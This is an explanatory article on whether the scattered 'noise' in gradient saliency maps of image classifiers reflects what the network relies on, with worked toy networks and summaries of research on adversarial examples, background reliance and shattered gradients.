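# Noise in saliency maps: whether it reflects a network's decision, and how occluding intermediate activations tests this

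## What a saliency map measures and what is called noise

A saliency map displays an image classifier's gradient as an image. For a given input image and class, the brightness of each pixel in the map shows how fast the classifier's score for that class changes as the corresponding input pixel changes. People use these maps to find out which parts of a photograph led a network to label it "gazelle", for example. Saliency maps are among the oldest attribution methods for neural networks. An attribution method gives each input feature a number meant to express its part in the decision.

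The maps usually look untidy, with some bright pixels on the gazelle and others scattered over the grass and sky in no visible pattern. Researchers call this scatter noise. The term describes only how the map looks, and whether the scattered pixels matter to the network's decision is disputed.

### From pixels to logits

A convolutional network turns an image into class scores through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant to produce a pre-activation. The ReLU function then sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged; its output is the activation. One filter's activations across all positions form a feature map, whose positions correspond to places in the image. Pooling layers shrink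 the feature maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The last layers combine the feature maps into one raw score per class, called a logit.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) trained a small network of this kind in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* and later used it for their occlusion experiment. It has two convolutional layers of 32 filters, a pooling layer, two convolutional layers of 64 filters, another pooling layer, a layer of 256 units and finally ten logits, one for each class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs. It classified 74.6% of the test images correctly.

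The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Saliency maps normally use the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced the usual form of the method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They explained the choice of logits when describing a related technique, which constructs an artificial image to maximise a class's score. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the image to concern only one class.

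With this choice, a saliency map can highlight pixels that don't affect the network's decision. The network decides by comparing logits, and it classifies an image correctly as long as the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the others, is positive. A pixel that raises all ten logits by the same amount changes neither the probabilities nor the margin, but it still shows up in the saliency map of every class.

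### The gradient and the ReLU gate

Write $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$. The saliency map is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Simonyan and colleagues motivated the saliency map with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, in which the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient supplies the weights. Pixels with large gradients are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one could expect such pixels to lie on the object.

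Software computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards from the logit to the pixels, through convolutions, fully connected layers, max-pooling and ReLU. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in their review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, that convolutions and fully connected layers are both matrix multiplications, which makes them easy to handle. Max-pooling sends the gradient back only to the unit that held the largest value in its block.

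Let $z_i^{(l)}$ be the pre-activation of unit $i$ in layer $l$ and $a_i^{(l)} = \max(z_i^{(l)}, 0)$ its activation. The slope of this function is 1 where $z_i^{(l)}$ is positive and 0 where it is negative. (At exactly zero there is no slope, and by convention one takes 0.) If $R_i^{(l+1)}$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the pre-activation:

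$$R_i^{(l)} = \mathbb{1}\big[a_i^{(l)} > 0\big] \cdot R_i^{(l+1)}.$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the gradient either passes unchanged or is blocked. Kim and colleagues write the condition on the activation, while *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses the pre-activation. The two conditions are equivalent because the activation is positive exactly when the pre-activation is. A barely active unit passes as much gradient as a strongly active one.

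A network small enough to work by hand has four pixels, three hidden units and two classes. Pixels 1 and 2 lie on a dog and pixels 3 and 4 on the grass behind it, with values $x = (0.9,\ 0.5,\ 0.1,\ 0.4)$. The hidden pre-activations are

$$z_1 = 0.5 - x_1, \qquad z_2 = x_2 + 3x_3, \qquad z_3 = x_2 - x_4,$$

and the logits are

$$S_{dog} = 2 - 4a_1 + 2a_2 + a_3, \qquad S_{cat} = 2 + 2a_1.$$

In the forward pass, $z = (-0.4,\ 0.8,\ 0.1)$, so the activations are $(0,\ 0.8,\ 0.1)$. The dog logit is $2 + 1.6 + 0.1 = 3.7$, the cat logit is 2 and the margin is 1.7. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of about 85%.

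Going back from the dog logit, the gradient at the three activations is $(-4,\ 2,\ 1)$. The gate of unit 1 is shut and the other two are open, which leaves $(0,\ 2,\ 1)$ at the pre-activations. Each pixel then collects gradient from every hidden unit it feeds, multiplied by the weight of the connection. Pixel 1 gets $-1 \times 0 = 0$, pixel 2 gets $1 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 3$, pixel 3 gets $3 \times 2 = 6$ and pixel 4 gets $-1 \times 1 = -1$. The finished map is

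$$M_{dog}(x) = (0,\ 3,\ 6,\ -1),$$

and its brightest pixel is on the grass.

These numbers hold only while the gates stay the same. If pixel 4 brightens by slightly more than 0.1, the third pre-activation turns negative, its gate closes, and the map jumps to $(0,\ 2,\ 6,\ 0)$.

### What the noise looks like

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) used an image of a gazelle to show that some of the pixels highlighted on raw gradient maps "seem randomly selected" to a human eye. The highlighted pixels match the regions a person would pick out only roughly at best. Kim and colleagues found large values even on uniform backgrounds. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still describes gradient-based methods as "quite noisy when visualized", and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) calls the plain gradient's maps noisy and cluttered.

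Saliency maps also contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with a network trained only on class labels, and reached an error of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%. They processed each map first, taking the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's. They then ran a colour segmentation algorithm and kept the largest connected piece, which removed isolated specks.

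Several groups have tried to measure the noise. Kim and colleagues summed the absolute values outside the object's outline and computed total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) adapts two classical noise estimators to attribution maps. All of these measure where the bright pixels lie or how irregular they are. A blurred map would score well on total variation even if the blurring had erased pixels that the network depended on.

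How noisy a saliency map looks also depends on how one turns the gradient into an image, because the gradient has positive and negative values, three colour channels per pixel and a very uneven spread of values.

Smilkov and colleagues got clearer saliency maps for ImageNet photographs by taking the absolute value of the gradient, which discards its sign. They reasoned that a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one, though both are balls. For handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset, the sign is worth keeping.

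Methods also differ in how they combine a pixel's three colour channels into one value. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among the channels, whereas Kim and colleagues summed them. If a pixel's gradient is $+5$ in red, $-5$ in green and 0 in blue, its strength is 5 under the maximum rule, which may place it among the brightest pixels in the map, but 0 under the sum.

Outliers have the largest effect on how the map looks. A few pixels have gradients far above the average, so on a linear scale the rest of the map comes out almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore capped values at the 99th percentile, and Kim and colleagues at the 0.5th and 99.5th. Capping makes both the object and the speckle easier to see.

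Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which gives sharper maps. Smilkov and colleagues warned that the sharpness may come from the photograph itself, and that if black is coded as zero, a black ball can never be highlighted, however much the classifier depends on it. The early maps published by Simonyan and colleagues were also smoothed, because each was the average of ten maps computed on cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

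Two papers can show maps of the same network and photograph, one much noisier than the other, because they differ in whether they take absolute values, how they assign colours and where they cap values. These choices change only how the gradient is displayed, and the dispute is about the gradient itself.

### The question

Smilkov and colleagues wrote in 2017 that one cannot tell in advance whether the noise reflects "an underlying truth about how networks perform classification" or comes from "more superficial factors". Pixels scattered over the image may be central to the decision, or the raw gradient may be a poor measure of importance. They leaned towards the second explanation and proposed a way of averaging the noise out, but conceded that they had no ground truth to check a map against.

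Eight years later the question was still open for people who work with these maps. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) computed gradient maps over training images to find which regions had influenced a later prediction, and found the same noise. They wrote that it "remains uncertain" whether the noise encodes real features of the learned model or results from the limits of the attribution method. They still smoothed it away, because it made the maps hard to read. Myana and colleagues also treat the noise as something to suppress, but they criticize a rival method for discarding "potentially informative gradient signal" along with it.

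### Three meanings of "informative"

Part of the trouble is that "the noise carries information about the decision" can mean at least three things.

Local sensitivity is how much the score changes for a very small change in a pixel or activation. The gradient measures exactly this, and nobody in the debate disputes that the software computes it correctly. A bright speck on the grass therefore means that a tiny change there would move the logit.

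Reliance is how much the decision changes when one removes a pixel, region or activation. This is closer to what people want from an explanation. Wang and colleagues define importance this way, but caution that removal does damage of its own, which is hard to separate from the loss of the feature. Researchers usually measure reliance by occlusion, replacing part of the image with a reference value and subtracting the new score from the old. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that a feature can change a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero if the score is flat around the image. The reverse happens even in a linear model. Kim and colleagues give the function $a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$ plus a constant, at the point $(3, 2, 1, 0)$. The fourth input has by far the largest gradient but contributes nothing because its value is zero.

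Label information is how well a pixel or region predicts the correct class in the dataset, regardless of how a given network uses it. A network may ignore a region that is enough to identify the class, or respond to one that predicts the class no better than chance.

The four-pixel network is enough to show how all three differ. The last column of the table gives the margin, originally 1.7, after setting a single pixel to zero and rerunning the network.

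| Pixel | Location | Value | Saliency | Margin with the pixel at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.9 | 0 | −1.3 |
| 2 | dog | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | grass | 0.1 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | grass | 0.4 | −1 | 2.1 |

Pixel 1 does not show up in the saliency map, yet it is the only pixel whose removal changes the classification from dog to cat. Its hidden unit is off at the current brightness, so small changes to the pixel have no effect. Setting the pixel to zero switches the unit on, which lowers the dog logit and raises the cat logit. Pixel 3 has the greatest local sensitivity, but removing it reduces the margin by only 0.6.

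Whether a pixel carries information about the label also depends on the data. Suppose pixel 3 takes random values in every photograph, while pixel 4 is above 0.3 in all pictures of dogs and below 0.3 in all pictures of cats. Then pixel 3 carries no information about the label, although the map is brightest there and the network relies on it a little. Pixel 4 alone would be enough to classify every image correctly, but this network uses it weakly and in the wrong direction, so removing it increases the margin.

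## The case that the noise is informative

The noise is informative if the network depends on pixels that look random to people. A map without them would then be easier to read but less accurate. Smilkov and colleagues raised this possibility without endorsing it. Its defenders can cite the exactness of the gradient, the way linear models cancel interference, adversarial attacks, and measurements of how much classifiers use backgrounds.

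### The gradient is exact

Computing a saliency map involves no sampling and no fitting, so a bright pixel really is one to which the logit is sensitive. For ReLU networks one can put this more strongly. As long as no gate opens or closes, every layer is a linear function of its input, and so is the network as a whole. With its gates as they stand, the four-pixel network of the previous section computes

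$$S_{dog} = 2 + 3x_2 + 6x_3 - x_4,$$

and the coefficients 3, 6 and −1 are the saliency map. They give the logit exactly: $2 + 1.5 + 0.6 - 0.4 = 3.7$. Pixel 3 lies on the grass and looks like noise, but anyone who deleted its term to tidy up the map would get 3.1, which is wrong.

A defender can also answer the objection that a saliency map concerns one logit while the decision depends on the margin between the top two. Subtracting the runner-up's map from the correct class's map gives the gradient of this margin, and any pixel that raises all logits equally cancels out. Smilkov and colleagues plotted something similar for photographs containing two objects, though they rescaled each map before subtracting.

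The formula holds only over a short distance, because it fails as soon as one gate switches, and a large network has far more gates than the four-pixel one. Smilkov and colleagues moved gradually from a photograph to a copy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, too little for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. The map for the original photograph was therefore exact for that photograph but inaccurate for images that looked the same to a person.

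A large coefficient also doesn't make a pixel important, even when it is exact. In the previous section, removing pixel 3 did less harm than removing pixel 1, whose gradient is zero. The argument therefore establishes only local sensitivity, which nobody disputed. To show that the network relies on the scattered pixels, a defender must explain why it would have learned to respond to them.

### Pixels that cancel interference

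One possible reason is that a network can need a pixel that carries no label information. Two pixels are enough to show this. Pixel 1 records a signal $s$, which differs between the classes, plus some interference $d$. Pixel 2 records only the interference:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

One might think of $d$ as the lighting, which brightens an animal and the grass behind it alike. A classifier that subtracts one pixel from the other recovers the signal perfectly:

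$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s.$$

The gradient is $(1, -1)$. In a map of absolute values the two pixels are equally bright, although the second says nothing about $s$.

Suppose $s$ is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and $d$ is 3 or −3 with equal probability for either animal. The classifier answers "dog" whenever its output is positive. Setting pixel 2 to zero changes the output by $d$.

| Animal | $s$ | $d$ | Output with both pixels | Output with pixel 2 at zero |
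|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | 1 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| cat | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| cat | −1 | −3 | −1 | −4 |

With both pixels, the classifier is always right. Without pixel 2, the sign of its output follows the lighting, so it is right only half the time. A guess at the animal from pixel 2 alone would also be right half the time. The classifier relies on pixel 2 completely, even though that pixel has information about the label only in combination with pixel 1.

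Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, built their analysis on this example. They were extending to neural networks an argument that Haufe and colleagues had made in 2014 about linear models in brain imaging. They describe the data by two directions, a signal direction $a_s = (1, 0)$ and a distractor direction $a_d = (1, 1)$, and the weights $w$ of a good linear model must satisfy

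$$w^\top a_s = 1, \qquad w^\top a_d = 0.$$

The solution is $w = (1, -1)$. The second condition requires the weights to be perpendicular to the distractor, which with two pixels fixes their direction up to sign. The signal determines only their sign and length. If pixel 2 picked up the interference at half strength, so that $a_d = (1, 0.5)$, the weights would have to be $(1, -2)$. Pixel 2 would then be the brighter of the two in the map, even though it contains no label information.

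Weights can cancel interference only if several pixels share it, so they cannot subtract noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Independent noise makes training favour small weights, and the smallest weights that still recover the signal point in the signal's direction. Whether this argument applies to image classifiers therefore depends on whether the interference in their inputs is mostly shared or mostly independent.

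Kindermans and colleagues looked for evidence in VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They divided each neuron's input into an estimated signal and a remainder, then measured how well a linear function of the remainder could predict the neuron's output. If the signal estimate is good, such a function can't predict the output. Estimates that followed the neuron's weights had some success in the first layer but did little better than estimates along random directions in the higher layers. Estimates along directions learned from data did much better in every layer. The researchers took this as a sign that the network operates largely in the regime where weights cancel distractors.

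Cancellation could also make some maps look noisy. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. In the first row of the table, the pixels are 4 and 3, so the products are 4 and −3. They add up to the correct output of 1, but most of each product is interference. The interference cancels when the network adds the products, but a heatmap shows each product separately. Kindermans and colleagues give this as the reason maps from layer-wise relevance propagation look noisy. In ReLU networks, that method's basic rule is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the pixel values.

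They argued that the gradient describes how a network extracts the signal, whereas people usually want to see the signal itself, so they did not conclude that people should keep the noise. Their methods replace the weights with the learned directions and produce crisper maps. A map that keeps pixel 2 is better for someone who wants to know what the computation depends on, but it will mislead someone looking for the evidence that the animal is a dog.

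A further difficulty is that weights can point away from the signal without cancelling anything. Suppose a pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image. Training updates its weight in proportion to the pixel's value, so the weight stays at its random starting value unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights. The saliency map still shows that random value. The VGG-16 measurement can't distinguish such weights from useful ones, since both are out of line with the signal. Removing the pixel does distinguish them, because the decision gets worse only if the weight was useful.

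### Many small changes add up

A defender can also point out that scattered sensitivity has large effects when many pixels change together. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32$ pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose that each value runs from 0 to 1 and that the margin changes by an average of 0.5 per unit change in a value. The smallest step in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, so changing one value by one step moves the margin by about 0.002.

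An attacker can choose the direction of each step by looking at the sign of the gradient, so that every change lowers the margin. If the gradient $g$ stays roughly constant over so small a step, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3072} \frac{|g_i|}{255} = \frac{3072 \times 0.5}{255} \approx 6.0.$$

That would overturn a confident decision, although no value has moved by more than one brightness level. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled, and the typical total would be about $0.5 \times \sqrt{3072}/255 \approx 0.11$. If two-thirds of the values lie on the background and the gradient is as strong there as elsewhere, the background contributes 4.0 of the total 6.0, so an attacker could change the label of a dog photograph without altering the dog's pixels.

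Researchers call images altered in this way adversarial examples, and the effect is at least as large in practice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, that classified 95.25% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019). They then capped the length of the attacker's perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Accuracy fell to 4.49% with a cap of 0.25 and to zero with a cap of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by 0.009, or a little over two brightness levels.

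One could put this down to a defect of the network, which happens to be sensitive in directions that have nothing to do with the classes. Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that the perturbations contain patterns which predict the class in ordinary photographs and which people can't see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, coded as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

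$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ that an attacker may choose from the permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Useful features that fail the second condition are non-robust. They carry label information, but a small perturbation can reverse what they indicate.

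To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set whose labels look wrong. They perturbed each training image until a standard network classified it as some other class, keeping the perturbation within length 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and then labeled it as that class. A person would see a normal picture of a dog labeled "frog". The researchers trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

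They ran the experiment in two versions. In the first, they picked the new class at random for each image, so the visible content had almost no connection with the label. In the second, they shifted every class to the next one in the list, so they labelled all dogs as frogs and all cats as deer. A network that learned visible shapes from the second training set would classify every dog in the test set as a frog and score close to zero. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes.

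| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%. The second version scores lower than the first but is more convincing. In the first version, a little of the accuracy may come from visible features, because the perturbation can slightly strengthen those too, as Gabriel Goh showed in a published response. In the second version, the visible features point to the wrong class and can only lower accuracy, so the 43.7% must come from patterns that people don't notice.

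The patterns also seem to be shared across networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images that they had perturbed with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

All this bears on saliency maps because attackers build the perturbations out of gradients. With the usual loss for a target class $t$, which is $L = -\log p_t$, the gradient is a weighted sum of the saliency maps of all classes:

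$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_c \big(p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = t]\big)\, M_c(x),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$. The attacker moves against this gradient. If the network is almost certain that it sees a dog and the target is "frog", the first step adds the frog map to the photograph and subtracts the dog map. So the new network learned to recognise frogs from patterns assembled out of saliency maps, which to a person look like noise.

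Ilyas and colleagues argued that methods for making saliency maps match human expectations, such as SmoothGrad, "hide features that are 'meaningful' and predictive to standard models". As long as networks rely on non-robust features, they wrote, no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. Networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations have cleaner saliency maps, which fits this account.

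This is the strongest of the four arguments for the informative view, because it connects gradients that look like noise with real label information. But it doesn't quite show that the scatter in an ordinary saliency map is informative. Ilyas and colleagues built each perturbation in 100 gradient steps, with each step starting from a slightly different image. Patterns that recur across steps accumulate, while anything that fluctuates tends to average out. The experiment therefore shows that gradients contain a predictive pattern, but a single raw map may contain much else as well.

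Some adversarial perturbations contain no useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that change a network's answer but don't transfer to other networks, and a new classifier trained on them learns nothing that generalizes. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result. A network can therefore be highly sensitive in directions that carry no information about the label, which is what a sceptic says about the noise in saliency maps.

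In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that non-robust features should count as features. They point out that a meaningless mark stamped on all training images of one class is also useful for classification. They argue that a real feature should also help a network that learns in some other way. They used Ilyas and colleagues' procedure to build one training set of mostly robust features and another of mostly non-robust ones. They then trained ordinary classifiers on these sets, along with three kinds of network that learn without labels. The first kind learns to match altered copies of the same image, the second to fill in hidden patches, and the third, a diffusion model, to remove added noise. They measured what each network had learned by putting a linear classifier on top of it.

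On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, an ordinary classifier using non-robust features reached 64.5% of its accuracy with natural images, while the diffusion model reached 14.1% of its own. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% for the classifier and 86.1% for the diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning.

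This objection to the informative view is weaker than it looks, because the saliency maps in dispute come from classifiers trained with labels, and such classifiers would be expected to use a shortcut that works for that training. The finding does count against the idea that people can learn something about dogs or frogs from the scatter, but it leaves open whether they can learn something about the network.

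### Classifiers use backgrounds

The last argument is that classifiers may use the background, where much of the noise lies. If they do, bright pixels on the grass around an object may correctly show what influenced the decision, though people tend to assume that a good classifier would ignore that part of the picture.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured this by separating objects from backgrounds in ImageNet photographs, which they sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They first trained networks on pictures with the object covered, and these networks classified about 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy could come from the size of the covered area, which roughly indicates the size of the object. But a network trained only on cut-out objects, without real backgrounds, scored about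 23% on the covered pictures, so the backgrounds seem to account for a sizeable part of the 40 to 50%.

Those scores concern label information. To measure how much networks rely on backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues pasted cut-out objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one set, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, such as another bird, and in the other it came from a random class. Pasting leaves rough edges in both sets, so the difference in accuracy is due to the kind of background. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had an accuracy of 82.3% on matching backgrounds and 76.3% on random ones. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points among the networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 among those trained only on the nine classes.

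The averages hide large effects on individual images. The network classified about 35% of the test images correctly in full but failed when the same object was placed on a random background. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. One insect background made the network classify about half of all other objects as insects.

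They also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, which made the background useless as a clue. Its accuracy on pictures without objects dropped to 15%, close to guessing. Its saliency maps highlighted more object pixels than those of the ordinary network. This would be expected if some of the scatter reflected the use of backgrounds, but the maps were compared only by eye, on two images.

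In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) took 232 ImageNet classes and, for each one, the five units in a network's last hidden layer that contributed most to the class's score. Crowd workers looked at the image areas that activated each unit and said whether they belonged to the object. Singla and Feizi called the unit's feature core if the areas belonged to the object, and spurious if they showed something that accompanies it, either the background or a separate object. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one.

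The researchers then tested a standard ResNet-50 by adding Gaussian noise to one feature's area at a time. They chose noise over blacking the area out because the network had not been trained on images with black patches and might have failed only because the patch was unfamiliar. The most striking case was the drake, a male duck, which the network normally recognised 95.4% of the time. Corrupting any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5%, while corrupting any core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%.

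The drake is an extreme case, but other classes are similar. In 34 of the 93 classes, corrupting some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than corrupting some core feature. When Singla and Feizi pooled the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious areas as from noise in core areas. However, adding noise to a feature is different from removing it. A network may fail on speckled water because it resembles gravel, for example, rather than because the network relies on the water.

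Later networks use backgrounds too. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on images with captions. They used software to paint over the object in 1,137 ImageNet photographs, and a person checked every result. Six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes. Across all 35 models, wrong answers fell among the 25 classes most similar to the right one nearly nine times as often as chance would predict.

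Moving an object from its natural surroundings to a background of black, white or random noise lowered these models' accuracy by 12 to 16 points. Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto scenes that were less and less typical of them, and accuracy dropped by 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar scenes. The decline persisted when they controlled for the object's size and position, though they concede that painting over and pasting may leave traces that affect the models.

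Models that answer questions about pictures show the same dependence. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked such models to count things in altered versions of familiar images, such as the stripes in a logo with one extra stripe. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models often still confirmed that an object was in the picture after the researchers erased it.

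So a bright pixel can matter to the network's decision even if it lies on the background, though backgrounds usually matter less than objects. Bersch and colleagues conclude that their models rely mainly on the object, and Kim and colleagues, who switched off activations inside their network, found that background activations mattered less than object activations.

A more basic problem is that all of these experiments altered whole backgrounds or large areas, while the dispute is about individual pixels. A region can affect the network's decision even if the scatter in saliency within it is meaningless. Suppose a stretch of water covers 1,000 pixels, each with the value 0.5, and the network takes a weighted sum of them to help it recognise drakes. Each weight is the sum of a common part of 0.01, which the network learned because drakes swim, and a part left over from training, which is 0.05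 or −0.05 at random.

In the saliency map, the water pixels have the values 0.06 and −0.04 in no visible order, so the map shows speckle. Setting the whole region to zero removes the common part's contribution of $1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 5$ from the logit. The leftovers mostly cancel, typically contributing only $0.05 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.8$ in either direction. Reshuffling the leftovers would change the speckle completely, but the water would still contribute about 5. An experiment that corrupts the water would therefore correctly show that the network relies on it, even though the pattern of bright and dark specks arose by chance during training.

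The leftovers would still matter to an attacker. If the attacker shifts each water pixel by one brightness level in the direction that lowers the logit, the total effect is $1000 \times 0.05/255 \approx 0.20$. With the common part alone, it would be 0.04. In this example, the speckle makes an attack through the water pixels five times as effective, but it has little to do with why the network recognises a drake in an unaltered photograph.

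## The case that the noise is spurious

People who think the noise is spurious accept that software computes the gradient correctly, but they deny that the bright specks show what the network relies on, or that the specks have anything to do with the classes. They have offered at least five explanations of where the specks come from, and several could be true at once. Proponents of these explanations don't all deny the same thing, and one explanation mainly covers why signal goes missing.

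### Gradients that change over tiny distances

Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the derivative of a class score may have sharp, meaningless fluctuations at small scales. Training optimizes a network's scores, but nothing in the usual procedure makes their derivatives vary smoothly. In a ReLU network, the derivative can jump whenever a unit switches on or off.

Suppose a score rises by 1 per unit of a pixel's brightness, with a small zigzag added. The zigzag is only 0.0001 high, but its slope alternates between 5 and −5, so the slope of the whole score is either 6 or −4, depending on the exact brightness. Each rise or fall of the zigzag spans 0.00002 units of brightness, almost 200 times less than the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, which is 1/255 or about 0.0039. Over that step, the score changes by 0.0039, give or take 0.0001. A gradient of 6 is therefore correct only over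 changes in brightness much smaller than the image can contain.

The evidence that real networks behave a little like this comes from the experiment in the previous section in which Smilkov and colleagues moved from a photograph $x$ to a copy $x + \epsilon$ that looked the same. As $t$ went from 0 to 1, they plotted for each colour value $i$ of a single pixel the quantity

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x + t\epsilon) \Big/ \max_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j}(x + t\epsilon).$$

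Dividing by the largest entry cancels changes that all pixels share. If a score depended only on a photograph's average brightness, through a zigzag function, its gradient would flicker along the path, but it would change by the same amount at every pixel and the map would stay a uniform grey. The plotted values still moved a great deal after the division, so the pattern of the map was changing as well as its overall strength.

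This evidence comes from one pixel in one photograph along one path. Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation a conjecture and asked for further evidence. They also said that SmoothGrad, their method of averaging maps over noisy copies of an image, might sharpen maps for some other reason, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

More systematic evidence comes from research on why deep networks are hard to train. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured how closely the gradient at one input resembles the gradient at inputs some distance away. They compared the results with white noise, in which every value is independent of its neighbours, and brown noise, in which each value is the previous one plus a small random step, so nearby values are alike. Averaged over 20 runs, the gradients of a 50-layer feedforward network were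 indistinguishable from white noise.

The gradients of residual networks, whose blocks add their output to their input, fell between brown and white noise. With batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations during training, the correlation between these gradients shrinks with the number of layers $L$ as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so going from 10 layers to 40 would halve it.

But these correlations are between inputs, while the noise in a saliency map is irregularity between neighbouring pixels. The average-brightness classifier's gradient can be made as unstable as one likes, yet its map has no speckle. Explaining speckle by unstable gradients therefore requires the further assumption that neighbouring pixels feed different units whose gates switch more or less independently. That seems plausible for a network with many filters.

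Max-pooling can shift the gradient between neighbouring positions. If a pooling block contains the values 0.50 and 0.49, the whole gradient goes to the first. If the second value rises to 0.51, the pooled output grows by only 0.01, but the whole gradient moves to the second position. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) describe this effect and a second one, in which noise activates inactive units and so opens new paths for the gradient. They argue that small perturbations move the bright regions of a map as well as changing their strength. In their example, noise that changed the prediction by about 1% visibly changed the map. However, their model forecasts weather, and image classifiers may be more or less sensitive.

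Fluctuation is evidence against treating a saliency map as a record of what the network relied on. If a speck would vanish in a photograph that looks identical and gets the same label, its brightness is weak evidence about why the network chose that label. Under this explanation, the gradient may still contain information about the label, but one has to collect it over many nearby images, as an attacker does when building an adversarial perturbation.

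### Saturation

A score saturates when more evidence no longer raises it. Smilkov and colleagues note that saturation is one reason a feature can matter and still have almost no gradient. Pixel 1 of the four-pixel network is such a feature.

Take a gazelle detector that needs to see only one horn. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be 1 when the left and right horns are visible and 0 when they are hidden, and let

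$$S = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - h_1 - h_2).$$

When both horns are visible, the expression inside the maximum is −1, so the gradient is zero for both horns and neither appears in the saliency map. Yet the detector relies only on the horns. Hiding one leaves the score at 1, but hiding both lowers it to 0.

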